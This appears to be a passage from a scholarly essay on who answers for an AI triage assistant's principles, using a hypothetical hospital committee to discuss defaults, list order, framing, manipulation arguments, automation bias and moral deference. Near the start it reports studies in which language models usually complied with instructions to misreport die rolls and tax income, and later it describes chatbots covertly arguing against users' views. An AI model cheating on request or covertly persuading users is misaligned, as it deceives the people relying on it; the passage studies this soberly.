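The agents themselves differed much more. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time in the die-roll task and 61% in the tax task, compared with 42% and 26% for people. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also usually complied. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may comply more or less often. The most effective warning Köbis and colleagues tested was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed right after the participant's instructions. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity was less effective. If current models respond similarly, a committee can be more confident about the effects of a specific prohibition than about those of a broad value.

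In another experiment, even closer to the hospital's situation, participants chose among several agents based on their past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest one if it was a machine.

The hospital's committee differs in that its members earn nothing when the queue moves faster, and sorting messages has no answer as plainly correct as the number on a die. But the hospital benefits from speed, and "serve more patients per hour" is a goal, like a setting on the dial. Members who would never vote to put patients with poor English last might vote for a target that has this effect. If the supplier had asked them to write down how long each kind of message could wait, they would have had to decide what to do about messages that need an interpreter.

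### What the committee could have foreseen

The members could have foreseen from the wording alone that patients who need an interpreter might wait longer, so they cannot excuse themselves by saying that the principle never mentioned language. The same is true of patients with several illnesses and those who write at length because they are frightened.

Only trial cases could have shown how the assistant recognises a slow message. It might go by length, number of questions or spelling. If it goes by spelling, it could put a short, misspelled message about chest pain last, even though a nurse could deal with it in a minute. A careful reader of the principle would have had no reason to expect that, because answering this patient quickly would have raised the number of patients served per hour.

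A small trial could easily miss the problem. If one message in 200 is both urgent and in broken English, a random sample of 30 has only a 14% chance of containing one:

1 − 0.995^30 ≈ 14%.

The committee would need about 600 messages for a 95% chance of finding the rare failure. Thirty dilemmas were usually enough for Yang and colleagues because they were comparing average scores, which takes fewer cases. The committee would need fewer messages if it chose urgent ones in broken English, but someone would first have to realize that such messages might be a risk.

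No one could have foreseen other harms at the time of the vote. Suppose the supplier replaces the assistant's model a year later, and the new one reacts as badly to the committee's sentence as Llama-3-8B did to the WHO guidance. The members could have foreseen that the supplier might change the model, but not that the change would delay, say, every message sent from a foreign phone number. If the supplier did not tell them about the change, the members have a good excuse for the harm to the first patient affected.

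Ignorance becomes a weaker excuse as complaints arrive. The committee can change the sentence at any meeting, so leaving it in place is also a choice, and the members now know more than they did at the first vote. Back then, they knew less about the patient with the urgent message than a nurse reading it would have. After a few months, if they have looked at the results, they may know more about which patients the assistant keeps waiting than any nurse who approves one message at a time.

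## How order, defaults and the make-up of a list shape a choice

The hospital's committee first saw the speed principle at the top of a numbered list. If it would have adopted a different principle had the same ten been listed in random order and without scores, some of the responsibility for its choice would seem to lie with whoever laid out the list.

Choice architecture is the order, defaults, wording and make-up of the options before a chooser. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call any feature of it that predictably changes behaviour a nudge, provided it doesn't forbid anything or significantly change economic incentives. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) distinguishes nudging from persuasion and coercion. The supplier's representative persuades the committee if she shows that faster service shortened waits at other hospitals. She coerces it if she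 threatens to withdraw the assistant unless the members vote for speed, and deceives it if she says the scores measure safety when they measure popularity. If she only lists speed first, she does none of these, but speed may still get more votes.

### Position

California randomises the order of candidates on its ballots, so researchers can separate the effect of a candidate's position from the candidate's appeal. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008) found that being listed first helped minor candidates and those in nonpartisan races. It made no clear difference to major-party candidates in general elections, presumably because most voters had already decided or could go by the party label.

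In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Thorsten Joachims and colleagues secretly reversed the order of some people's search results. These people still favoured results near the top, but they clicked on lower ones more often than people who saw the usual order. Both position and quality affected what they chose.

Language models may be less sensitive to position than people are. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models with the participants in Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people sampled and downloaded unfamiliar songs. When 48 songs appeared in a randomly ordered list, people strongly favoured those near the top. Most of the models spread their choices almost evenly, and only two small ones showed a modest preference for the top.

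The researchers suggest that people find exploring 48 titles too demanding. If so, a list of ten principles should produce less bias, unless the committee is too busy to read all ten.

Order affects moral judgements as well as voting, searching and choosing songs. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and other people moral dilemmas in different orders, including dilemmas about whether to kill one person to save five from a runaway trolley. The order changed the philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, and also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

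This study is closer to the hospital's situation because it involves experts and principles, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the order of the dilemmas, not the ranking of the principles. Their result is a reason to doubt that an ethics committee's expertise protects it from order effects, though it doesn't show how many votes a principle gains from being placed first.

### Defaults

A default is the option that takes effect if nobody chooses another. If the hospital's approval form arrived with the speed principle already ticked, that principle would be the shortlist's default.

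*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering nearly 74,000 people. Each dataset compared the uptake of an option when it was the default with its uptake when people had to opt in. Making the option the default increased uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. But the results varied widely, with a clear positive effect in 46 datasets, no clear effect in ten and a negative effect in two. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo, and a tick beside the highest-scoring principle looks very much like a recommendation.

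Organ donation is the nearest of these choices to a moral one. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes a study in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donation was the default, but only 42% did when it was not. If we assume that nobody reacted against the default, we can divide the participants into three groups:

- 42% would have donated under either default.
- 18% would not have donated under either.
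- 40% would have gone along with whichever default they were given.

The default explains only the third group's choices. Most of those people probably wanted to donate, since 79% of participants chose to do so when they had to decide with nothing preselected. The default of not donating therefore seems to have kept many people from the choice they would have made if asked.

A committee that accepts a pre-ticked principle is in a similar position. The tick may have changed its decision or only saved it some trouble, and no one can tell which from the vote alone. To find out, the members would have to choose without the tick.

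### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are one kind of nudge, and researchers disagree about how well nudges work in general. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which can inflate such averages. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this and got an average of 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

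Neither reply shows that defaults don't work. Szaszi and colleagues make an exception for defaults in their pessimism about nudges. Maier and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a decision, the category that includes defaults. Their corrected average effect for this category was 0.12, but plausible values ranged from 0 to 0.43.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero can hide real effects. The corrections for publication bias assume that the true effects of different nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. Under that assumption, the 91% share of positive results among published estimates implies that researchers left many negative results unpublished. Alternatively, most nudges may have small positive effects and a few may have large ones. A method that does not assume a bell curve gave an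 average of 0.37 for the positive results, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.14 to 0.60. The research blog Data Colada argues that such results should not be averaged at all because they are not comparable.

To avoid missing unpublished studies, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the complete records of two organisations that test nudges for governments. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that the average effect in these 126 trials was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in studies published in academic journals. But the trials mostly tested letters, reminders and simplified forms, and the main analysis left out defaults.

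The overall average is therefore a poor guide for the hospital. A reminder to see the dentist and a pre-ticked box on an approval form are both nudges, but we have much better reason to expect a large effect from the box. But results vary too widely across default studies to predict how much the box would influence a particular committee.

### Visible scores

The hospital's list shows scores as well as an order. Music Lab tested this combination in two experiments, using download counts as the scores. In one, participants saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, but the songs appeared in a random grid. In the other, they saw the counts in a list with the most downloaded song first. Each experiment had eight separate groups, so that different songs could become popular in different groups, and a ninth group that saw no counts.

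Hashemi and colleagues reanalysed the data to see what best predicted a song's popularity. In their results, a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match:

| How closely popularity matched | Counts shown in a random grid | Counts shown, most popular first |
|---|---|---|
| The choices of people who saw no counts | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| The choices of the first 30 people in the same group | 0.32 | 0.72 |

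With the counts alone, a song's popularity depended mainly on how much people liked it when they judged for themselves. When the songs were also in order of popularity, the first 30 people's choices became the better predictor. Even so, in 15 of the 16 groups, the later half of the downloads matched what people chose without seeing counts more closely than the earlier half did.

The hospital's scores come from software, so they would not automatically produce this kind of feedback. But they might if the supplier scored principles partly by how many hospitals had adopted them. The first few committees' choices, even careless ones, could then determine which principles later committees saw at the top of the list.

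The language models were more sensitive than people to visible counts. When the songs were in random order, the models' choices departed from their independent judgements about nine times as much as people's did, on average, compared with four times as much when the songs were ordered by count. More capable models generally departed less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level when the songs were ordered by count. The comparison is rough because the models read lyrics while people listened to songs. Still, a hospital that asks a second model to check the supplier's list should probably remove the scores first.

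### Wording

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) that wording can reverse a choice about other people's lives. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the first programme. When they instead said that 400 people would die under the first programme, and reworded the second to match, only 22% chose the first.

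"Serve more patients per hour" similarly mentions only a benefit. "Let patients wait longer if their messages take longer to answer" describes much the same policy by its drawback. If the committee would adopt the first version and reject the second, while understanding that both would have the same results, its vote depends on something other than the reasons for and against the policy. A supplier could reduce the problem by describing each principle by both its benefit and its drawback.

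### What the list leaves out

A careful reader can compensate for a bad order by starting from the bottom, but she can't compare principles that are missing from the list. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) examines such omissions on Timee, a Japanese app for short-term jobs. Workers save jobs they like, and the app notifies them when shifts become available. In its simulations, a system that recommended the jobs workers were most likely to save concentrated on popular jobs with few openings, so workers saw too little of the jobs that needed people.

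The researchers designed a system that also accounted for unfilled shifts. In the simulations, it raised the share of job-seekers who found work from 57.6% to 70.0%. They then tried it for a month in one prefecture and compared the results with those in a neighbouring one. More workers found jobs through the app, but the number of jobs they saved hardly changed. A comparison of two prefectures is fairly weak evidence, and choosing a shift is not a moral choice. But the study shows how a list can fit people's preferences and still leave out what they need.

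The hospital's supplier could make the same mistake without meaning to. If it scores principles by how much hospital staff like them, the list might include ten agreeable principles about speed and politeness and leave out a less popular one about urgent messages. The committee could read all ten in random order, in neutral language and without scores, and still have no way of knowing what was left out.

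### A list arranged to produce one result

None of these experiments involved choosing an AI's principles, and none shows that a person whose choice changed lacked responsibility for it. The most serious challenge to the committee's responsibility is a philosophical argument about manipulation.

Pereboom, who thinks nobody deserves blame in the strongest sense, imagines four cases in which a man called Plum murders a woman for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists directly influence Plum's reasoning as he decides. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community trained him to do so. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything people do. In every case, Plum acts on his own desires and responds to reasons. Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in the first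 case and that no difference between the cases is enough to make him responsible in the fourth.

We can build a similar series for the hospital:

1. **A tailored list.** The supplier wants the committee to choose speed. It tries thousands of arrangements on simulations of the members until it finds one that produces that result. The members discuss the list sensibly and vote for speed.
2. **A standard list.** The supplier knows nothing about the members, but puts speed first because most committees choose the top item.
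3. **An unintended ranking.** Nobody at the supplier cares which principle wins. The scoring formula happens to put speed first, with the same effect on the vote.
4. **A random order.** A clerk shuffles the ten principles, and speed happens to land on top, again with the same effect.

The argument would then be:

1. The committee is not responsible for choosing speed from the tailored list.
2. No difference between that case and the random one affects its responsibility.
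3. Therefore, the committee is not responsible for choosing speed from the randomly ordered list.

If this argument works, it excuses almost anybody who chooses from a list, since every list has some order.

The philosopher Michael McKenna distinguishes two ways to answer manipulation arguments. Someone who gives a hard-line reply rejects premise 1 and argues that the members considered the options, could see their faults and voted for what they thought best, so they are responsible even if the supplier arranged the result. An uncomfortable consequence is that victims of expert manipulation could deserve as much blame as people who received an honest list.

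Defenders of a soft-line reply reject premise 2. They hold that the committee is responsible in the random case but not in the tailored one, because of how the choice came about. Fischer and Ravizza's account does not seem to support this reply. It excludes processes that somebody else has implanted in the agent, but the supplier exploited the members' existing habits of reading and comparing rather than implanting new ones.

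The hard-line reply is more convincing if the supplier changed only the order, because the committee could still read the list, notice that speed might endanger someone and vote against it. Plum's neuroscientists, by contrast, interfere with his reasoning itself.

The soft-line reply becomes more plausible if the supplier removed every principle about urgency and listed speed alongside nine absurd alternatives. Members who had no reason to suspect this would have at least a partial excuse. They would have the same excuse if the software had removed those principles by accident, because they would still be blamelessly ignorant of the alternatives. The supplier's intention matters indirectly, because people who are hiding something often make it harder to discover.

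### Influence that is easy to resist

Some defenders of nudging say that nudges should be "easily resistible". But an influence can be hard to resist because people do not notice it, and the philosopher Luc Bovens argued that nudges "work best in the dark". The order of a ranked list may therefore be hard to resist, even though voting for the seventh principle takes no more effort than voting for the first.

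*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by combining 117 effects from 23 publications. Nudges that came with an explanation changed behaviour at least as much as hidden ones. The evidence is narrow, since 88% of the effects involved defaults and nearly all the studies took place online or in laboratories. In the few studies that included a group without a nudge, explaining the nudge made no significant difference.

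When people follow a default they know about, they may be unable to resist it, or they may simply not mind following it. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, supports the second explanation. It reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours, not on whether anyone tells them about the nudge.

If that is right, an ordinary ranking is little excuse for the committee. Members who already thought urgent patients should come first would probably have voted against speed wherever it appeared. The ranking would have influenced members with no settled view more, but forming a view was their job. They might deserve somewhat less blame than if they had chosen speed from a neutral list, because the layout made a good decision harder, though not unreasonably hard.

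The excuse is stronger if the nudge is combined with other pressures. Opting out is no longer easy if the committee has three minutes for the item, the box is already ticked, and the form requires a written justification for any other choice. Requiring a justification also goes beyond an ordinary nudge, because it makes disagreeing more work.

### Who answers for the list

A list's effect on the vote does not depend on whether anybody intended it. A member who follows the ranking has the same control over her vote whether a supplier put speed first to influence her or a formula put it there without anyone intending to. Intention matters more for the supplier's responsibility. If the supplier put speed first to sell more assistants, it used the committee's habits for its own ends. If its engineers never thought about the order, they may have been negligent.

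No list is completely neutral, so the people who design one are not at fault just because its order affects the result. Their responsibility depends on why they chose that order and what they could have foreseen. After decades of research on defaults, a supplier that ticks one principle in advance can hardly claim it didn't know this might affect the choice. It has a better excuse for misjudging the size of the effect, which Jachimowicz and colleagues say designers often do.

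A supplier with many customers could measure the effect of ticking a principle in advance. It could send the list to 100 hospitals, with the speed principle already ticked for a randomly chosen half. Chance alone would rarely make the two halves differ by more than 20 percentage points in how often they chose that principle, so an effect as large as the 27-point average for defaults would probably be visible. If the supplier learned that its tick was deciding the vote and kept it anyway, it would knowingly be making part of the hospital's decision.

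Telling the committee about the tick would be more honest, but it would not transfer all the responsibility to the members. If defaults work just as well when people know about them, a supplier can foresee that its warning may change nothing.

A supplier can also wrong the committee without changing the result. Dung argues that the moral objections to a nudge do not shrink in proportion when it turns out to be weaker than expected. If a supplier secretly arranges a list to mislead members who would have chosen speed anyway, the supplier is to blame for the attempt, but the arrangement does not explain the patient's harm.

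The hospital may share responsibility for the design, since its own manager might have asked for ten principles instead of fifty, or for a single recommended option to save time. The supplier is more clearly responsible for what is missing, because its staff could examine all 1,000 candidates while the committee saw only ten. If the supplier had offered the full set and a summary of what the software removed and why, committee members who ignored them would have a much weaker excuse for not knowing that the set included a principle about urgency.

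## Automation bias and deference on moral questions

A summary of the principles the software rejected would help the hospital's committee only if its members were willing to doubt the software. In experiments with simulated flights and medical images, people have often followed a machine's advice even when they could have seen that it was wrong. Moral questions are harder still, because the committee has no instrument to check the answer against, and philosophers disagree about whether people should ever accept a moral conclusion on someone else's word.

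### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching and judging for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The committee would make this kind of error if nobody thought about emergencies because the list didn't mention them. Automation bias also leads to errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it. The committee would do this if it adopted the speed principle despite having read a report that patients who need interpreters already wait longest.

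Skitka measured both errors in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students did a simplified flying task in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid was imperfect but their other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong directions on six others.

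| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

As the last row shows, the students did better overall with the aid, so their reliance on it was justified, even though a careful user of a good aid will sometimes follow it into a mistake. Their reliance became a bias when they followed the aid over gauges they knew were accurate and could have read at a glance.

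Complacency is a related problem, in which people monitor a machine too little. In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. A committee with forty items to approve in an afternoon is at risk. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgement.

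### Why people stop checking

One explanation for automation bias is that checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. People corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction required extra work, and those with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

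People also learn to trust a machine that is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. But too much trust cannot be the whole explanation. Skitka's students followed most of the aid's wrong directions even though they underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%.

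Skitka and Kathleen Mosier also suggested that people treat a machine like another member of the team and so feel less responsible for the shared task, an effect known as diffusion of responsibility. If they are right, adding people may not help, because each person has one more colleague to rely on. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because both crew members might have been saving effort instead.

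The evidence that making people accountable reduces automation bias is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but that trying to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Perhaps careful pilots are also the ones who feel accountable. Recording each committee member's vote may therefore help less than the hospital hopes.

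Skitka and her colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This makes sense, because a warning to check the machine's advice doesn't help when the machine has given none. Omissions may therefore be the more worrying errors for a committee with a ranked shortlist.

### Experts who follow and people who refuse

Expertise gives some protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists,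 the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the results don't show how often a real AI would mislead radiologists.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor diagnosed six invented patients and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

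Every doctor in that trial could consult the AI, so the result does not show whether bad advice is worse than none. Another experiment suggests that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without it.

These experiments used far more wrong advice than a good system would give. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used an actual AI system's predictions. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's predictions. Their estimates improved overall, but wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the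 AI less.

Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 702 young members of the public to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. When an AI gave the wrong answer on the easier images, an estimated 18.2% of the public switched to it, compared with 8.3% of the cadets. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues surveyed them three years after the public, when AI was more familiar.

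They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it, so it may not be strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) provide clearer evidence in *Algorithm Aversion*. They asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with money at stake. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

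An ethics committee could trust its software too much or too little. It might approve the top principle on every list the software produces for a year, then ignore a correct warning from it after one embarrassing failure.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also accept a machine's advice when it suits their prejudices and check it when it doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this selective adherence. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, they describe three experiments in the Netherlands in which people made a decision about public employees with the help of a prediction. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

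The first experiment, with 605 people, found no sign that they followed the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904, found that people were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. In that scandal, Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm that wrongly singled out families, many of them from ethnic minorities, as likely benefit cheats.

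In this study, at least, the evidence for selective adherence among officials is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. But some evidence from American courts points toward it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that a defendant's race helped to predict when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice, and that Black defendants received longer sentences.

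This makes it harder to tell a good selector from a bad one. Suppose a member of the hospital's committee believes that patients with poor English mostly write about trivial problems. She might reject four of the software's principles after careful thought and accept the speed principle at once because its effects seem fair to her. Judging by her record, she would appear to think independently of the software, even though she had failed to check the one recommendation that would harm somebody.

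### Moral advice from machines

Researchers can test for automation bias in radiology by comparing a radiologist's rating with the correct one. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the bias is hard to prove for many other decisions, because it is difficult or impossible to identify the outcome an unbiased person would have reached. This is especially true of choices between moral principles. Experiments on moral advice therefore measure whether a machine changes people's judgements, not whether it makes them worse.

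Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl describe one of the best-known experiments on moral advice from AI in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). They repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed 767 Americans one of these answers and asked them to judge such a dilemma. The participants' judgements tended to follow the advice, and it made little difference whether they knew that a chatbot had written it or thought it came from a human adviser. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgement without it.

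The dilemmas were imaginary and the chatbot was an early one, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a committee in 2026. The participants' confidence in their own independence may matter more, because if people cannot tell that advice has influenced them, a committee member's sincere assurance that she made up her own mind is weak evidence that she did.

Later research shows that people can dislike the idea of a machine adviser and still rate its advice highly. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, found that people trusted a machine less than a human who gave the same moral advice. But Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that Americans rated GPT-4o's answers to moral problems as slightly more moral, trustworthy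 and thoughtful than those of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column.

Current models can also argue for a conclusion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

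If moral principles are like economic policies in this respect, a slight slant in the assistant's everyday answers is less of a risk to the hospital than one meeting at which the committee asks a model to defend the top-ranked principle. Asking for a defence is reasonable, and members who are persuaded will at least have reasons to give a patient. But a machine that can beat debate champions can presumably, like them, argue well for whichever side it is given. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias in medicine and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The committee would learn more by also asking for the best case against the top principle.

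### Is it wrong to take morality on trust?

Suppose the members find no argument persuasive and adopt the speed principle only because the software ranked it first. This is moral deference, which means accepting a moral claim on another's word without understanding the reasons for it. Relying on the software's estimate of waiting times would not be moral deference, because the estimate is a factual claim.

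Sarah McGrath (2009), in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference*, observes that deferring to others on moral questions seems odd in a way that other deference does not. Nobody minds if you believe that your car needs a new clutch just because a mechanic told you. It is stranger to believe that eating meat is wrong just because a friend told you, even if the friend is right.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, Alison Hills (2009) argues that morality requires moral understanding as well as true beliefs. This includes being able to explain in your own words why something is wrong and to work out what the same reasons imply in a similar case. Someone may come to know that eating meat is wrong by taking a friend's word for it, but she gains neither ability. She cannot justify herself to others, and although she does the right thing, she does not do it for the reasons that make it right.

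David Enoch (2014) replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* that other people's interests matter more than the quality of our own thinking. In his example, he supported several wars and later concluded that he was wrong, while a friend opposed them from the start. They now disagree about another war. If Enoch trusts his own judgement, he runs a greater risk of supporting an unjust war than if he defers to his friend. He accepts that something is missing when a person defers, but thinks it would be self-indulgent to expose others to that risk so that he can make up his own mind.

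Enoch's argument is strong in the hospital case, where any harm from the committee's independence would fall on patients. A patient with an urgent message has little reason to care whether the members understood the principle that got her a quick answer.

However, Enoch's example involves a single yes-or-no decision, whereas a committee must keep interpreting a principle for as long as it is in use. When the supplier asks whether an automatic reply counts as serving a patient, members who understand why they wanted speed can work out an answer, but those who deferred have only the five words to go on. They could ask the software again, but if they do this every time, they give up the control over the assistant that choosing its principles was meant to provide. The abilities Hills describes therefore help patients as well as reflecting well on the committee.

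### "The machine knows better"

The hospital's committee might use Enoch's reasoning to argue that its own choice is pointless:

1. The software ranks moral principles more reliably than we do.
2. People ought to defer to whoever, or whatever, judges more reliably.
3. If we defer, our choice adds nothing to the ranking.
4. Therefore, our choice ought to add nothing.

If this is right, the members could do their duty only by becoming a formality, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible for the result.

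Premise 1 has some plausibility. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, note that members of hospital ethics committees seldom have time to review all the relevant information, listen to some colleagues more than others and are prone to groupthink. They propose using AI to predict what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. Their test case is deciding which patient should receive a donated kidney. They would first survey people to find out which features of a patient they consider morally relevant, and then use machine learning to predict their judgments. The aim is to help people apply their own standards, and a system that succeeded might well be more reliable than a committee with these weaknesses.

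Premise 2 is too simple. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical AI that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly, and raises the question of how the doctors could know when to overrule it. If there are two possible diagnoses and the errors are independent, only the AI is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and only the doctor is right in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. So when they disagree, the AI is right about 69% of the time. A doctor who overruled it at every disagreement would reduce accuracy from 90% to 80%. But a doctor who knows about an allergy that the AI has no record of should overrule it in that case, however accurate it is on average. Similarly, members who know how long the hospital's patients wait for an interpreter have a reason to reject the speed principle, and an otherwise better judge may not have that reason.

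Judgements of degree give another reason not to defer completely. Suppose the committee and the software each estimate what percentage of patients a principle would make worse off. The software's estimates are typically wrong by 10 points and the committee's by 20, with independent errors and no tendency to guess too high or too low. To get the most accurate average, we should weight each estimate by one divided by the square of its typical error. The software then gets a weight of

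(1 ÷ 10²) ÷ (1 ÷ 10² + 1 ÷ 20²) = 0.8,

and the committee gets 0.2. The typical error of the average is

1 ÷ √(1 ÷ 10² + 1 ÷ 20²) ≈ 8.9 points,

which is better than the software's 10. A judge who is half as accurate can still improve the result.

Researchers measure how far people follow advice with a similar number, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

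If the committee first guesses 30%, sees the software's estimate of 10% and settles on 14%, the weight it gives the software's estimate is (14 − 30) ÷ (10 − 30) = 0.8, as it should be. Rosbach and colleagues report that people usually give others' advice a weight of about 0.3, though general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI gave its advice a weight of about 0.54. In Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment, the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's first estimate did.

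The committee's 0.2 helps only if its errors are independent of the software's. Members who see the software's estimate first may just adjust it a little, and their judgement will then repeat its mistakes. So the members can add something even if premise 1 is true, but they should write down their own views before they open the list.

Premise 3 can be true of the ranking without excusing the committee. In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) discuss a proposed system that would give people moral advice based on the values they declare. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers worry that its users would be left to decide only whether to comply. Liu and colleagues reply that the user keeps all the power, and the responsibility, to accept the advice, reject it, ignore it or get a second opinion.

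The experiments on automation bias suggest that people may not use that power. But the committee still chooses to defer, and its members can do so well or badly. They decide which system to trust, on which questions, and what would make them stop trusting it. If they had good grounds for trusting the software to rank principles for a hospital, and no warning that it might overlook emergencies, they have a reasonable defence when a patient is harmed. If they trusted it because it gave scores to two decimal places, they were careless to defer, and that carelessness left them ignorant of the flaw. In either case, they have to answer for their reasons for trusting the software. This is a real responsibility, though a smaller one than answering for the principle itself.

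### What evidence of moral reliability could there be?

The committee's defence therefore depends on what it knew about the software's moral reliability. A supplier might offer an accuracy score as evidence. In 2021, researchers released Delphi, a system that gave moral verdicts on actions typed in by users. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022), Delphi was 92.1% accurate, but this measured only whether human raters approved of its answers.

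Delphi classified it as okay to tell a Christian that God does not exist but wrong to tell a Muslim the same. Unless the two cases differ in a morally relevant way, at least one verdict is mistaken, and we can know this without knowing which. The committee could test its software in the same way by rewording principles without changing their meaning and checking whether the ranking changes. It could also include a few principles that everybody at the hospital agrees are terrible and check that they rank near the bottom. These tests can expose an unreliable system, but a system that passes them could still be wrong about the questions that divide people.

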